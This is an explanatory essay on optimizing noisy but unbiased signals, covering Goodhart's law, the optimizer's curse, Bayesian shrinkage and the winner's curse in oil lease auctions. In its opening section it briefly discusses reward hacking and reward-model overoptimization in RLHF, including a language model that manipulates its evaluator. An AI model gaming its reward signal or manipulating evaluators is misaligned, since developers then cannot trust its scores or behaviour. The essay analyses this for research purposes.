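# When optimizing a noisy but unbiased signal is safe and when it is not

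## What it means to optimize a noisy signal, and three ways it fails

Most decisions rely on estimates. An employer hires on a test score, an oil company bids on a geologist's estimate of the oil under the seabed, and a developer trains a language model to write answers that a second program rates highly. Each of them selects on a signal that measures what they want with some error. Warnings about this practice are usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

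That is too strong if taken literally. Some imperfect signals stay useful however strongly we select on them, while others mislead after a little selection. The average size of the error is often a poor guide to which will happen. The frequency of very large errors matters more, as does whether they fall on good or bad options.

### Six candidates and a test

Suppose six people apply for one job. A test measures how valuable each would be to the employer, but its scores are 10 points too high for three of them and 10 points too low for the other three.

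| Candidate | True value | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | +10 | 50 |
| B | 40 | −10 | 30 |
| C | 50 | +10 | 60 |
| D | 50 | −10 | 40 |
| E | 60 | +10 | 70 |
| F | 60 | −10 | 50 |

The employer hires E, who scored 70 and turns out to be worth 60. Nobody in the pool was worth more, and a random pick would have been worth 50 on average, so the test helped the employer choose well, even though E is worth 10 points less than the score.

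In symbols, U = V + X, where V is the true value, U is the signal the employer sees, and X is the error. This is true by definition, because X is just the difference between U and V. Only claims about how X behaves are assumptions. The employer's disappointment equals the winner's error, which is 10 points here.

The test is unbiased because its errors average zero at each true value, or E[U | V] = V. For example, the two candidates worth 50 scored 60 and 40. An employer, however, sees only the score and has to estimate the true value from it. A signal is calibrated if the true values behind each score average out to that score, or E[V | U] = U. This test is badly calibrated. Candidates who scored 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 have average true values of 40, 50, 50, 50 and 60, so those who scored 60 are worth no more on average than those who scored 40.

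The same thing happens when errors are normally distributed. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) considered an unbiased estimate of an effect, where both effects and errors are normally distributed around zero. If the two have equal variance, the true effect for any given estimate is on average half the estimate. Halving every estimate (a form of shrinkage) makes the estimates calibrated but biased, because they then understate the effects that really are large.

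No correction can make an estimate U of a true value V both unbiased and calibrated unless it removes all error. Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015) derive this well-known result in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*. If U is unbiased, the average of U × V equals the average of V². If U is calibrated, the average of U × V equals the average of U². The average squared error, (U − V)², is the average of U² minus twice the average of U × V plus the average of V², which is zero when U is both unbiased and calibrated.

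Calibration also depends on the pool of people being tested, whereas unbiasedness depends only on the test, as long as the errors depend on nothing but chance and the true value. If everyone in the pool is worth 60, for example, someone who scores 50 and someone who scores 70 are both worth 60. A correction that suits one pool can therefore be wrong for another. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) raises this worry about the textbook remedy, which is to replace the raw signal with a Bayes estimate, the expected true value given the signal and a prior assumption about the pool. The Bayes estimate removes the predictable disappointment, but it is often infeasible to compute and shouldn't be trusted unless the prior allows for the world as it actually is.

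### Three meanings of "safe"

The employer's choice was good but still disappointing, so "safe" needs more than one meaning. Under the strictest definition, optimizing a signal is safe if the winner is, on average, as good as its score. Anyone who has to budget based on the score needs this kind of safety.

A weaker requirement is that picking the option with the highest signal is the best choice given the available information. When only the signal distinguishes the options, this holds exactly when E[V | U] never falls as U rises. In the hiring example, E[V | U] is 40, 50, 50, 50 and 60 as the score rises, so no rule that uses only the scores can do better on average than hiring the person who scored 70.

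An even weaker requirement is that the choice be no worse, on average, than not optimizing. Without optimizing, an employer would hire at random and a trained system would stay as it was.

All three tests apply to every case that follows. A calibrated signal passes them all, provided that the other options' scores give no further information about the winner's true value, but an unbiased signal may not. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, true values follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and the signal is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. Suppose two options have signals of 10.5 and −8. The first is almost certainly worth 0.5 and the second 2, because true values near 20 or −18 practically never occur. A rule that takes the highest signal therefore picks the worse option. With many options, the rule still does better than chance because it finds the best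 of those whose signals are 10 too high, but it ignores the other half, whose signals are 10 too low.

Unbiased signals can do worse than that. Suppose half of a large pool is worth 60 and is measured without error, while the other half is worth 40 and its readings are equally likely to be 30 points too high or too low. The errors average zero at each true value. But the highest score is 70, and everyone who has it is worth 40, while a random pick would be worth 50 on average, so this signal fails in all three ways.

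Writers on Goodhart's law draw the line between success and failure in different places. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reserve "reward hacking" for cases that fail the weakest test, in which optimizing the signal leaves the true reward below that of the "base policy", the behaviour the system started from. They argue that merely mediocre results should not count, so a definition needs a threshold, and the starting point is a natural one. They also require that the signal correlate with the true reward under the base policy, to exclude signals that were never any good. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use "catastrophic" for cases in which extreme optimization leaves the average true value no higher than where it began. Such optimization is wasted effort rather than a catastrophe in the usual sense, though that may be bad enough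 for a developer who was relying on it to make a system behave well.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimizing the signal is useless for the true goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign version. In this version, as the cutoff for selecting options rises, the signal gradually stops correlating with true value among the options above it, but their average true value keeps rising. So optimizing a signal isn't necessarily harmful just because the signal no longer helps rank the top options.

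### Regressional, extremal and adversarial failure

The outcomes above describe how badly things go. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) instead examine what breaks the link between signal and goal, building on Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

The employer's case was a regressional failure. Selecting for a high signal also selects for lucky errors, so the winner tends to be worse than its score. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of basketball, where height helps, but a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably be no match for the best player, who was only 6 feet 3 inches tall. Manheim and Garrabrant say that nobody can avoid this failure with an inexact measure. They are right that selecting on such a measure does worse than selecting on the true value, but once the signal is calibrated, the winner no longer tends to be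 worse than its score. *Goodhart Taxonomy* calls this the most benign of the failures and advises taking the highest signal anyway when nothing else is wrong. That advice is usually sound, but the signal that is always off by 10 shows that it needs a condition on the shape of the error.

Extremal failure occurs when optimization reaches options where the signal no longer tracks the true value as it did among ordinary ones. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, would have struggled to play. He stood 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, and he needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to such a failure. A simplified rule may fit the ordinary range but fail outside it, as a straight line does when the true relation is a curve. Or the relation itself may change at some boundary, as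 when a wind gauge is accurate up to its design limit but reads too low beyond it. Either way, errors that average zero over the whole pool may not average zero among the options with the highest signals.

Adversarial failure requires someone or something that looks for errors in the signal. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) describes how the authorities in French-colonial Hanoi tried to get rid of rats by paying a bounty for their tails. Before the bounty, a severed tail was decent evidence of a dead rat, but rat catchers responded by cutting off the tails and releasing the rats so that they could breed and supply more tails.

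Manheim and Garrabrant's fourth type, causal failure, occurs when someone changes the signal in a way that doesn't affect the goal, like a person who carries an umbrella hoping to make it rain.

Extremal and adversarial failure are easy to confuse because an ordinary search for high scores also finds errors. A program that compares thousands of options and keeps the highest-scoring one finds large errors incidentally, because error is part of the score, and how soon it finds them depends on how common they are. An opponent uses errors to serve its own goal. It can study the scoring rule and then produce the one kind of option that the rule overrates, however rare that kind was before. Low average error therefore gives some protection against an ordinary search but very little against an opponent. An attack program built to find a system's mistakes counts as an opponent, even if it has no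 real goals of its own.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, make much the same distinction. They attribute the decline they saw in their language models mainly to extremal failure and reserve "adversarial" for a model that actively manipulates its evaluator, which they thought theirs were too weak to do. The distinction can blur, however. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a search through a large and rich enough space will inevitably come across options that carry out adversarial strategies, so a search that starts without an adversary may end up selecting one. They also expect the failures to appear roughly in order as optimization gets stronger, from regressional first to adversarial last, so good behaviour under mild optimization is weak evidence of good behaviour under stronger optimization. The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*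 objects that the adversarial category is too broad and that its definition refers to agents while the others refer to statistics, although its author has mostly dropped the second objection.

### Tails, best-of-n and reward models

How far a search can go wrong depends partly on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed otherwise. Suppose an error above some size occurs in one of every 1,000 options. With a light, exponential tail, an error above twice that size occurs once in a million. With a heavy tail in which the chance falls as the cube of the size, it occurs once in 8,000. Normal distributions are light-tailed and financial returns are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues note that when two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to something very large, the most likely reason is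 that one is extreme and the other ordinary. This is why the tail of the error X matters so much when U = V + X is very high.

Optimization pressure is how hard one selects on the signal. The simplest way to apply it to a language model is best-of-n, which means drawing n answers to the same question and keeping the one with the highest score. Training applies pressure by changing the model's policy, which is its probability of giving each possible answer. How far the policy has moved is usually measured by its KL divergence from the starting policy, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)), where P is the new policy, Q is the old one, and the sum runs over all answers x. With natural logarithms, the units are called nats. A model that now always gives an answer it used to give one time in a hundred has moved by log 100, or about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n −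 (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and about 10 for 60,000. They caution against using KL to compare different methods, since training moves the policy much further in KL than best-of-n does for the same amount of optimization.

The scores usually come from a reward model. People mark the better of two answers, and a developer trains a neural network on many such choices to score any answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model by trial and error, making high-scoring answers more probable. Most developers subtract a penalty for KL divergence, so that training maximizes E[U] − β·KL, where β is the amount subtracted per nat of divergence. The penalty is meant to keep the model's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its errors are presumably small.

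Here, U is the reward model's score and V is the actual quality of the answer. Unlike a shaky thermometer, a reward model ordinarily gives the same answer the same score every time, so rescoring the answer does not average the error away. Errors can cancel only across different answers, and if a language model has learned to produce one overrated kind of answer, the same error raises its score each time.

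## Choosing among projects by their estimated value

Errors in estimates do the least damage when they come from chance alone and nobody is looking for them. A company choosing between investment projects is often close to this case. Its analysts estimate what each project would be worth, and it funds the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, examined what such a company should expect to get from its choice. They define a project's true value as the figure analysts would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real study might cost $50,000 while the full analysis would cost millions, so the study's estimates contain errors.

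Suppose the company compares three projects that are all worth exactly zero. The estimates are independent and unbiased, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate averages zero, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the company expects to gain 0.85 from a project that will gain it nothing. If it chooses this way every year, its projects will keep falling short, even though its analysts are no more inclined to overestimate than to underestimate. Smith and Winkler call this the optimizer's curse. (The winner's curse, in auctions, is an older relative.)

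### Why unbiased estimates disappoint

The curse does not depend on the projects being equal or on the errors being normal. Let Uᵢ be the estimate for project i and Vᵢ its true value. Let c be the chosen project, which has the highest estimate, and b the project that is truly best. Then

U_c − V_c ≥ U_c − V_b ≥ U_b − V_b.

The first inequality holds because V_b is at least as large as V_c, and the second because U_c is at least as large as U_b. The right-hand side is the error in the estimate for the best project. This error averages zero because which project is best depends only on the true values, and the estimates are unbiased whatever those values are. The disappointment on the left is never smaller than this error, so its average is at least zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that presents the proof in this form, adds that a chance of choosing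 wrongly is enough to make the average positive. Even if all the projects are equally good, the average is positive if another project sometimes gets a higher estimate than b. The proof also holds when the errors differ in size or are correlated with one another.

Comparing more projects makes the curse worse, though at a slowing rate. For equally good projects with independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is the average of the highest of n errors:

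| Number of projects | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disappointment, in standard deviations of the error | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.04 | 3.24 |

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) derives the distribution of the largest of n errors. If each of n independent errors falls below x with probability F(x), they all do with probability F(x)ⁿ. A single normal error falls below 2 standard deviations about 97.7% of the time, but 30 such errors all do so only about half the time.

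A short argument shows why the expected highest error grows slowly with the number of projects, n. Suppose the errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let t be any positive number. The exponential of t times the highest error is at most the sum of the exponentials of t times each error, and that sum averages n·exp(t²/2). The highest error therefore averages at most (log n)/t + t/2. This bound is tightest when t = √(2 log n), where it equals √(2 log n). With a million projects, the expected disappointment is only 4.9 standard deviations. The bound does not hold for errors with heavy tails.

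### Disappointment is not the same as choosing wrongly

A company that chooses among equally good projects will be disappointed, but it cannot choose wrongly. To see how disappointment differs from choosing wrongly, suppose that three projects are worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, with errors that still have a standard deviation of 1.

| Gap Δ | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment | Figure printed in 2006 | Average loss from choosing wrongly |
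|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The original paper understated the expected disappointment, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after Tim Nieman pointed out the mistake. With a gap of 1, the company chooses the best project 73% of the time and its expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures without the correction.

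Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake to an error in their simulation model. The figures they first printed match a different quantity, which is the winner's estimate minus the value of the best project. Disappointment is the winner's estimate minus the winner's own value. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call these the global and the selective winner's curse, and show that they differ by exactly the regret, which is what the decision maker loses by not having the best option:

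(U_c − V_c) − (U_c − V_b) = V_b − V_c.

This identity gives the last column of the table. With a gap of 1, the average regret is 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32. A random choice would lose 1 on average, so choosing by the estimates avoids about two-thirds of that loss, even though they overstate what the company will get. Regret is greatest at moderate gaps, because mistakes lose little when the gap is small and are rare when it is large.

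The statistician Andrew Gelman draws the same distinction in *The optimizer's curse*, a blog post from July 2026. In his account, a naive estimate of what the optimizer's decisions will bring is too optimistic, but the decisions themselves aren't bad. Gelman had encountered the problem in decision trees, in a 2007 paper with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu that they wrote independently of Smith and Winkler. In their tree, chance first determines which of several situations the decision maker is in, and she then picks one of two options. An analyst might value the whole tree by taking the higher estimate in each situation and averaging the results. If both options are always equally good and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, this overstates the tree's value by 0.56 on average. Adding more situations does not reduce this overestimate, because the estimate for every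 situation is too high on average.

Gelman and his colleagues tried two remedies. One was the parametric bootstrap, which involves simulating new data from a fitted model to measure how much choosing inflates the result. The other was a hierarchical Bayesian model, which Smith and Winkler also used. Gelman considers their paper better than his own, partly because they make a stronger case that the problem matters. He notes that they compare many options with different levels of uncertainty, while his paper deals with many choices between two options.

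### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about a project's value, and to combine it with what the decision maker believed beforehand. Suppose that the true values of projects of this kind follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and that the error in the estimate is normal with standard deviation σ. Given an estimate U, Bayes' rule assigns each possible true value v a probability density proportional to

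exp(−(v − m)²/2τ² − (U − v)²/2σ²).

The exponent is quadratic in v, so this is another normal distribution, and its mean is at its peak. The peak is where (v − m)/τ² = (U − v)/σ². Solving for v gives the posterior mean, which is another name for the Bayes estimate:

E[V | U] = m + α(U − m), where α = τ²/(τ² + σ²).

The factor α is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between projects. It is close to 1 when errors are small, so the estimates barely change, and close to 0 when errors account for most of the variation, so every estimate ends up near the prior mean.

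If the prior is right, the expected disappointment from using posterior means is zero. Let D be all the data, and let Mᵢ = E[Vᵢ | D] be the posterior mean of project i. Suppose the company picks a project c by any rule that uses only D. Given D, the choice is fixed, so the chosen project's true value averages M_c, which is what the company expected to get. Since this is true for every possible D, it is true on average. The rule could be to take the highest posterior mean, the second highest, or the project whose name comes first in the alphabet. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that no rule using the same data can do better on average than taking the highest posterior mean, because M_c is what the company will get on average. Smith and Winkler do not explicitly address this result.

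Choosing by posterior mean prevents disappointment because posterior means are calibrated, even given the data on every other project, and the company chooses from those data without knowing the true values. A reader of Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), a post that popularized the remedy, objected that the adjusted figures are just new estimates, so the same problem should arise again. The raw estimates have that problem because they are unbiased but not calibrated.

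However, the data must include everything that affected the selection. In the Meta paper *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) contrast two uses of A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to randomly chosen users. If a company tests many different changes, launches those whose results pass a threshold, and then estimates the effect of each, the posterior means need no further correction. If it instead tests one change many times and keeps only the tests that pass, its estimate will be too high, even after ordinary shrinkage, because it ignores the evidence from the discarded tests.

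The guarantee seems paradoxical when the prior is extremely wide, because α is then nearly 1 and the posterior means are nearly identical to the raw estimates, yet the raw estimates disappoint and the posterior means do not. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that the guarantee averages over true values that really do come from the prior. When the prior is that wide, the projects' true values usually differ by much more than the errors, so the highest estimate seldom belongs to the wrong project. Someone who uses a wide prior merely out of ignorance does not get this guarantee.

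### When the highest estimate is the right choice

If all the projects have the same prior and errors of the same size, α is the same for all of them. Shrinkage then moves every estimate the same fraction of the way toward m without changing their order. Choosing the project with the highest raw estimate (greedy choice) is therefore optimal, and the company needs shrinkage only to know how much to budget.

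Let eₙ be the average of the highest of n standard normal draws, as in the first table. The estimates have a variance of τ² + σ², so the highest of n estimates averages m + eₙ√(τ² + σ²). The true value of the project with that estimate averages m + eₙτ²/√(τ² + σ²). If m = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the project chosen from ten has an average estimate of 2.18 and an average true value of 1.09, while the best of the ten is worth 1.54 on average. With 1,000 projects, the figures are 4.58, 2.29 and 3.24. In both cases the chosen project is worth half its estimate on average, but its average true value keeps rising as the company compares more projects.

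Greedy choice remains optimal even if the true values are not normally distributed, as long as the errors are normal and equal in size, and the projects are independent draws from the same pool. This follows from Tweedie's formula, which *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* (2019) gives for the mean and variance of the true value:

E[V | U] = U + σ²ℓ′(U) and Var(V | U) = σ²(1 + σ²ℓ″(U)).

ℓ is the logarithm of the density of the estimates across the pool. Differentiating the first expression gives 1 + σ²ℓ″(U), which is the variance divided by σ². A variance cannot be negative, so the expected true value never falls as the estimate rises. Demski and Garrabrant's signal, which was always off by 10, could favour the worse option because its errors were not normal.

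### When shrinkage reverses the order

Errors are rarely equal, because companies know more about some projects than others. Suppose the true values have a prior mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. Project A is speculative, with an estimate of 10 and an error standard deviation of 10. Project B is better understood, with an estimate of 6 and an error standard deviation of 2.

For project A, α = 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, so its posterior mean is 2.0. For project B, α = 25/(25 + 4) ≈ 0.86, so its posterior mean is 5.2. The company should therefore fund B, even though A has the higher estimate. A would need an estimate of about 26 to match B's posterior mean. There is still about a one in four chance that A is the better project.

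Ignoring this does more harm when there are many projects. Suppose the company has 15 projects with errors like A's and 15 with errors like B's, all from the same prior. The highest estimate among the poorly measured projects averages 19.4, but the project behind it is worth only 3.9 on average. For the well-measured projects, the corresponding figures are 9.3 and 8.1. Greedy choice usually picks a poorly measured project, so the company would do better to choose only among the well-measured ones. Greedy choice from the full list still beats a random pick, which is worth 0 on average.

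The reversal also depends on the prior. If the standard deviation of the true values were 20 instead of 5, A's posterior mean would be 8.0 and B's would be 5.9. The order switches at a prior standard deviation of about 11.8. When the estimates have unequal errors, a funder therefore has to know roughly how much the projects' true values vary to choose between them.

### Where the prior comes from

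Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy because the decision maker may have no way of knowing these distributions. In the method he prefers, which doesn't need them, the company sets the lowest value q that it would accept, and picks the project whose estimate could be furthest off before the value fell below q. A project with estimate U and error scale σ tolerates an error of (U − q)/σ, measured in units of σ. If q = 0, project A tolerates 1 unit and project B tolerates 3, so B wins. They tie when q = 5, and above that A wins. The choice of q thus takes over much of the prior's role in the decision, and the method steers a company that demands a high return toward the project it knows least about.

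An analyst can often learn the prior from the estimates themselves, an approach called empirical Bayes. The estimates have a variance of τ² + σ², so if σ is known from the size of the study, subtracting σ² leaves an estimate of τ². *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators* (Rasmusen, 2021) builds up the best-known version, the James–Stein estimator, from the case of a single estimate. If the true value is μ and the analyst multiplies the estimate by a, the average squared error is (1 − a)²μ² + a²σ². The first term is the squared bias from shrinking, and the second is the remaining variance. The total is lowest at a = μ²/(μ² + σ²), which is always below 1. Some shrinkage toward zero would therefore always help, but the right amount depends on μ, which is unknown.

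With several estimates, the analyst can work out the amount from all of them together. For k estimates with the same error variance, the James–Stein estimator multiplies each by

1 − (k − 2)σ²/(U₁² + … + U_k²).

Suppose five projects have estimates of 8, 5, 2, −1 and −4, with σ = 4. The squares of the estimates add up to 110, so the shrinkage factor is 1 − 48/110 ≈ 0.56, and the leading estimate falls from 8 to 4.5. As *On Estimating Many Means, Selection Bias, and the Bootstrap* (2013) recounts, Charles Stein showed in 1956 that a suitable form of shrinkage beats the raw estimates whenever there are three or more normal means to estimate. This holds for any fixed true values, without a prior. But the improvement is in the squared error summed over all the projects, so the winner may still fall short of its estimate. The basic formula also multiplies every estimate by the same factor, so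 it cannot correct a choice between projects like A and B.

A company that has run many experiments can instead estimate τ from them. *On Post-Selection Inference in A/B Tests* describes this approach and a more flexible one for experiments with unequal errors. The flexible method gives more weight to past experiments whose estimates and precision are similar to the current one's. It assumes less about the shape of the prior but may need a lot of data.

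Companies with only a few options to compare and no history are in a harder position. Berman and colleagues tested an empirical Bayes method on two treatments. With only two, the method estimates τ² from the single difference between their averages, so the estimate is very noisy, and the method can pull down the estimated value of a treatment that really is far better. They simulated experiments with 20 to 100 people, running each setting 20,000 times, and found that no correction was best for every purpose. Raw averages gave the least regret throughout, as expected when both treatments have equally precise estimates. In simulations fitted to data from Optimizely, a commercial testing platform, Bayesian shrinkage gave the lowest squared error, but raw averages again gave the least regret.

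Smith and Winkler also suggest a hierarchical prior, in which the prior mean is uncertain. The estimates shrink toward a compromise between the analyst's initial guess at the mean and the average of all the estimates. For example, if every project in an industry does better than the analyst expected, the compromise moves up.

For people who have no relevant history, *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) recommends a default prior whose width is proportional to the error in each estimate. It attributes systematic overestimates in research to the usual flat prior. The proposed default reduces exaggeration but does little to help choose between A and B. If the prior is normal, scaling its width with the error makes α the same for both projects, so A still ranks above B.

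### Correlated errors and wrong priors

The simplest formulas assume that the projects' errors are independent. In practice, the estimates often share an assumption, such as the chance that a new technology will work or the amount of oil in a field. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good projects whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the winner is overestimated by half that amount on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the winner is not overestimated on average. If the errors are always opposite, one estimate is always too high, which is the worst case.

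An error common to every project cannot affect which one ranks first, although it can leave a large gap between the budget and the result in any one year. An error shared by only some projects is more dangerous. If half of the proposals assume too high an oil price, they may all rise to the top together. Correlated errors also make it harder to correct for selection bias. *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) notes that earlier methods, including an empirical Bayes correction based on Tweedie's formula, assume independent estimates. When the errors are mostly shared, these methods discount differences between projects that are largely real.

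The effect of a wrong prior depends on whether the estimates are equally noisy. Take ten projects with τ = σ = 1 again. An analyst who thinks that τ is 2 will use α = 0.8 instead of 0.5 and expect the winner to be worth 1.74, when it will be worth 1.09 on average. The company still funds the project it would have chosen with the correct prior, and the average shortfall is 0.65, compared with 1.09 if it had used the raw estimate. When some estimates are noisier than others, the same mistake can change which project the company funds.

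Mudd and colleagues tested shrinkage with several wrong priors in simulations. A single normal prior removed the bias when it was correct, but it shrank the winners too much when the true effects were larger than the prior mean implied, or when their distribution had heavy tails. With very heavy tails, it did worse than no correction at all. Their alternative widens the prior for experiments with large estimates, so the correction gets smaller as the estimate grows. If σ and τ are both 1, the ordinary formula reduces an estimate of 10 to 5, while theirs reduces it to about 9.6.

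They then compared the methods on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new users or advertisers. The average absolute difference between the first estimate and the repeat, multiplied by 1,000, was 1.280 for raw estimates, 1.121 for ordinary shrinkage and 1.012 for the new method. The new method's figure is about a fifth lower than that for raw estimates, although all three figures include the random error in the repeats. The new method makes little correction to extreme estimates, which is sensible when large effects are real and the errors are roughly normal. If the errors, rather than the true effects, had heavy tails, the extreme estimates would need the most correction.

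A model can also be accurate on average but wrong about the option an optimizer selects. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a decision maker can set a treatment anywhere between 0 and 1. The past data come from random settings, the fitted model is accurate and calibrated on those data, and the analysts use separate samples to choose a setting and to evaluate it. Even so, the setting with the highest predicted benefit lies where data are sparse, and its true benefit is zero. This is an extremal failure, because the model is calibrated across past settings but not at the chosen one. According to the paper, ordinary linear regression with many variables can fail in the same way, because an optimizer can exploit errors in regions that the data barely cover.

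## Bidding for oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico

When a company bids in an auction, its competitors help decide which of its estimates it ends up paying for, which makes the same kind of error more costly than when it chooses among its own projects. The best-studied example is the sale of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, where the US government has auctioned leases on tracts of seabed, most of them about 5,000 acres, since 1954. Before a sale, companies can run seismic surveys but cannot drill exploratory wells, so they have only a rough idea of what a tract holds. Companies submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder usually gets the lease and pays what it bid, whether or not it finds oil. It also owes the government a share of any revenue, one-sixth for most of the leases discussed here.

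In the early 1960s Atlantic Refining, later part of Atlantic Richfield, won nearly every tract it bid on at one sale, and the cost strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, one of its researchers, describes the company's first attempt to fix the problem in AAPG Explorer's *bidding science saved*. The geologists lowered their estimates of the chance of finding oil, the geophysicists lowered their estimates of the size of the deposits, and the research department took off another 30% or so. None of them knew what the others were doing, and the company bought nothing at the next sale.

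Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell published a better answer in 1971 in *Competitive Bidding in High Risk Situations*, which introduced the term "winner's curse". *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler 1988) quotes their complaint that since 1950 the Gulf had paid "something less than the local credit union". The three argued that a company tends to win the tracts it overvalues and lose the ones it undervalues. Its estimates can therefore be right on average over all the tracts it bids on but too high on average for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* later used a formal model to show that this holds much more generally.

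### One tract, several estimates

Suppose a tract is worth $10 million to whichever company wins it, but none of the bidders knows its value. Economists call this a common-value auction. Each company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between $4 million and $16 million, so the estimates are unbiased.

Four estimates divide that range into five gaps of equal average length. The highest estimate therefore averages $13.6 million, four-fifths of the way up the range. If every company bids its own estimate, the winner loses $3.6 million on average.

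A bidder doesn't know that the tract is worth $10 million, so it has to reason from its own estimate. Suppose a company's estimate is $13 million and, before the survey, it had no reason to favour any value in the neighbourhood over another. The tract could be worth anything from $7 million to $19 million, with an average of $13 million. But if the tract were worth $19 million, $13 million would be the lowest possible estimate, and no rival's could be lower. If it were worth $7 million, all three rivals' estimates would be lower. Winning therefore makes the low values more likely. If ε is the largest possible error, the chance that all n − 1 rivals have estimates below U when the tract is worth V is

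((U − V + ε)/2ε)ⁿ⁻¹.

Weighting each possible value by this chance gives the formula in Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*:

E[V | U is the highest of n estimates] = U − ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With four bidders, a company whose estimate is $13 million breaks even by bidding $9.4 million. With seven, it has to bid $8.5 million.

| Companies bidding | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
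|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average winning estimate, $ million | 12.0 | 13.6 | 14.5 | 14.9 |
| Reduction needed to break even | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Further reduction in equilibrium | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Winner's profit if all bid 70% of their estimates | 1.60 | 0.48 | −0.15 | −0.44 |

The last row uses a rule of thumb that Kagel describes in AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, which is to bid 30% below one's estimate. If every company does this, the one with the highest estimate still wins. The winner makes money against a few rivals but loses money against many.

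The break-even bid always falls as rivals are added, but a company that bids exactly that much earns nothing on average. It earns more by bidding lower, even though it wins less often. The best size for this extra margin shrinks as rivals are added, so competition pushes bids up while the winner's curse pushes them down. In this example the two effects almost cancel. In equilibrium, where no company could gain by changing only its own strategy, each bids about $6 million below its estimate, however many rivals it has.

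The curse is easier to see in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid. A company's bid doesn't affect the price it pays if it wins, so it has no reason to lower its bid to leave room for profit. It should bid what the tract would be worth if its strongest rival had the same estimate. With an estimate of $13 million, it should bid $10 million when there are four bidders and $8.7 million when there are seven.

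### Why shrinkage is not enough

Shrinking estimates toward a prior average, the standard correction for the optimizer's curse, does little here because the company's estimates are already calibrated. In the example, tracts it estimates at $13 million are worth that much on average, but the ones it wins are worth less because winning also depends on rivals' estimates. The company can't see those estimates when it bids, so it has to work out what winning would imply about them.

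The bidders in a common-value auction are also all estimating the value of the same tract, so the highest estimate is always the one with the most favourable error. When a company chooses among its own projects, the one with the highest estimate may actually be better than the others.

The bidder also pays for its error, because overestimating a tract raises its bid, whereas overestimating one of its own projects does not usually make the project cost more. Once the survey is done, not bidding costs nothing further. Bidding the raw estimate is worse than not bidding, so it fails even the weakest test of safety.

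Atlantic Richfield settled on bidding roughly 30% of its estimate, adjusted for the competition and the uncertainty. Many managers disliked this because it meant winning fewer leases, and five to ten years could pass before anyone knew whether a purchase had paid off.

### What the leases earned

*Competition and Performance in OCS Oil and Gas Lease Sales* (Mead, Sorensen and colleagues, 1980), a report for the US Geological Survey, was the largest early study of returns. It covered 1,223 leases from 17 sales on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS) between 1954 and 1969. It combined government records of payments and production with estimates of exploration and operating costs, and projected production to 2010 at the latest. Companies abandoned 62% of the leases without producing anything, and another 15% produced oil or gas at a loss.

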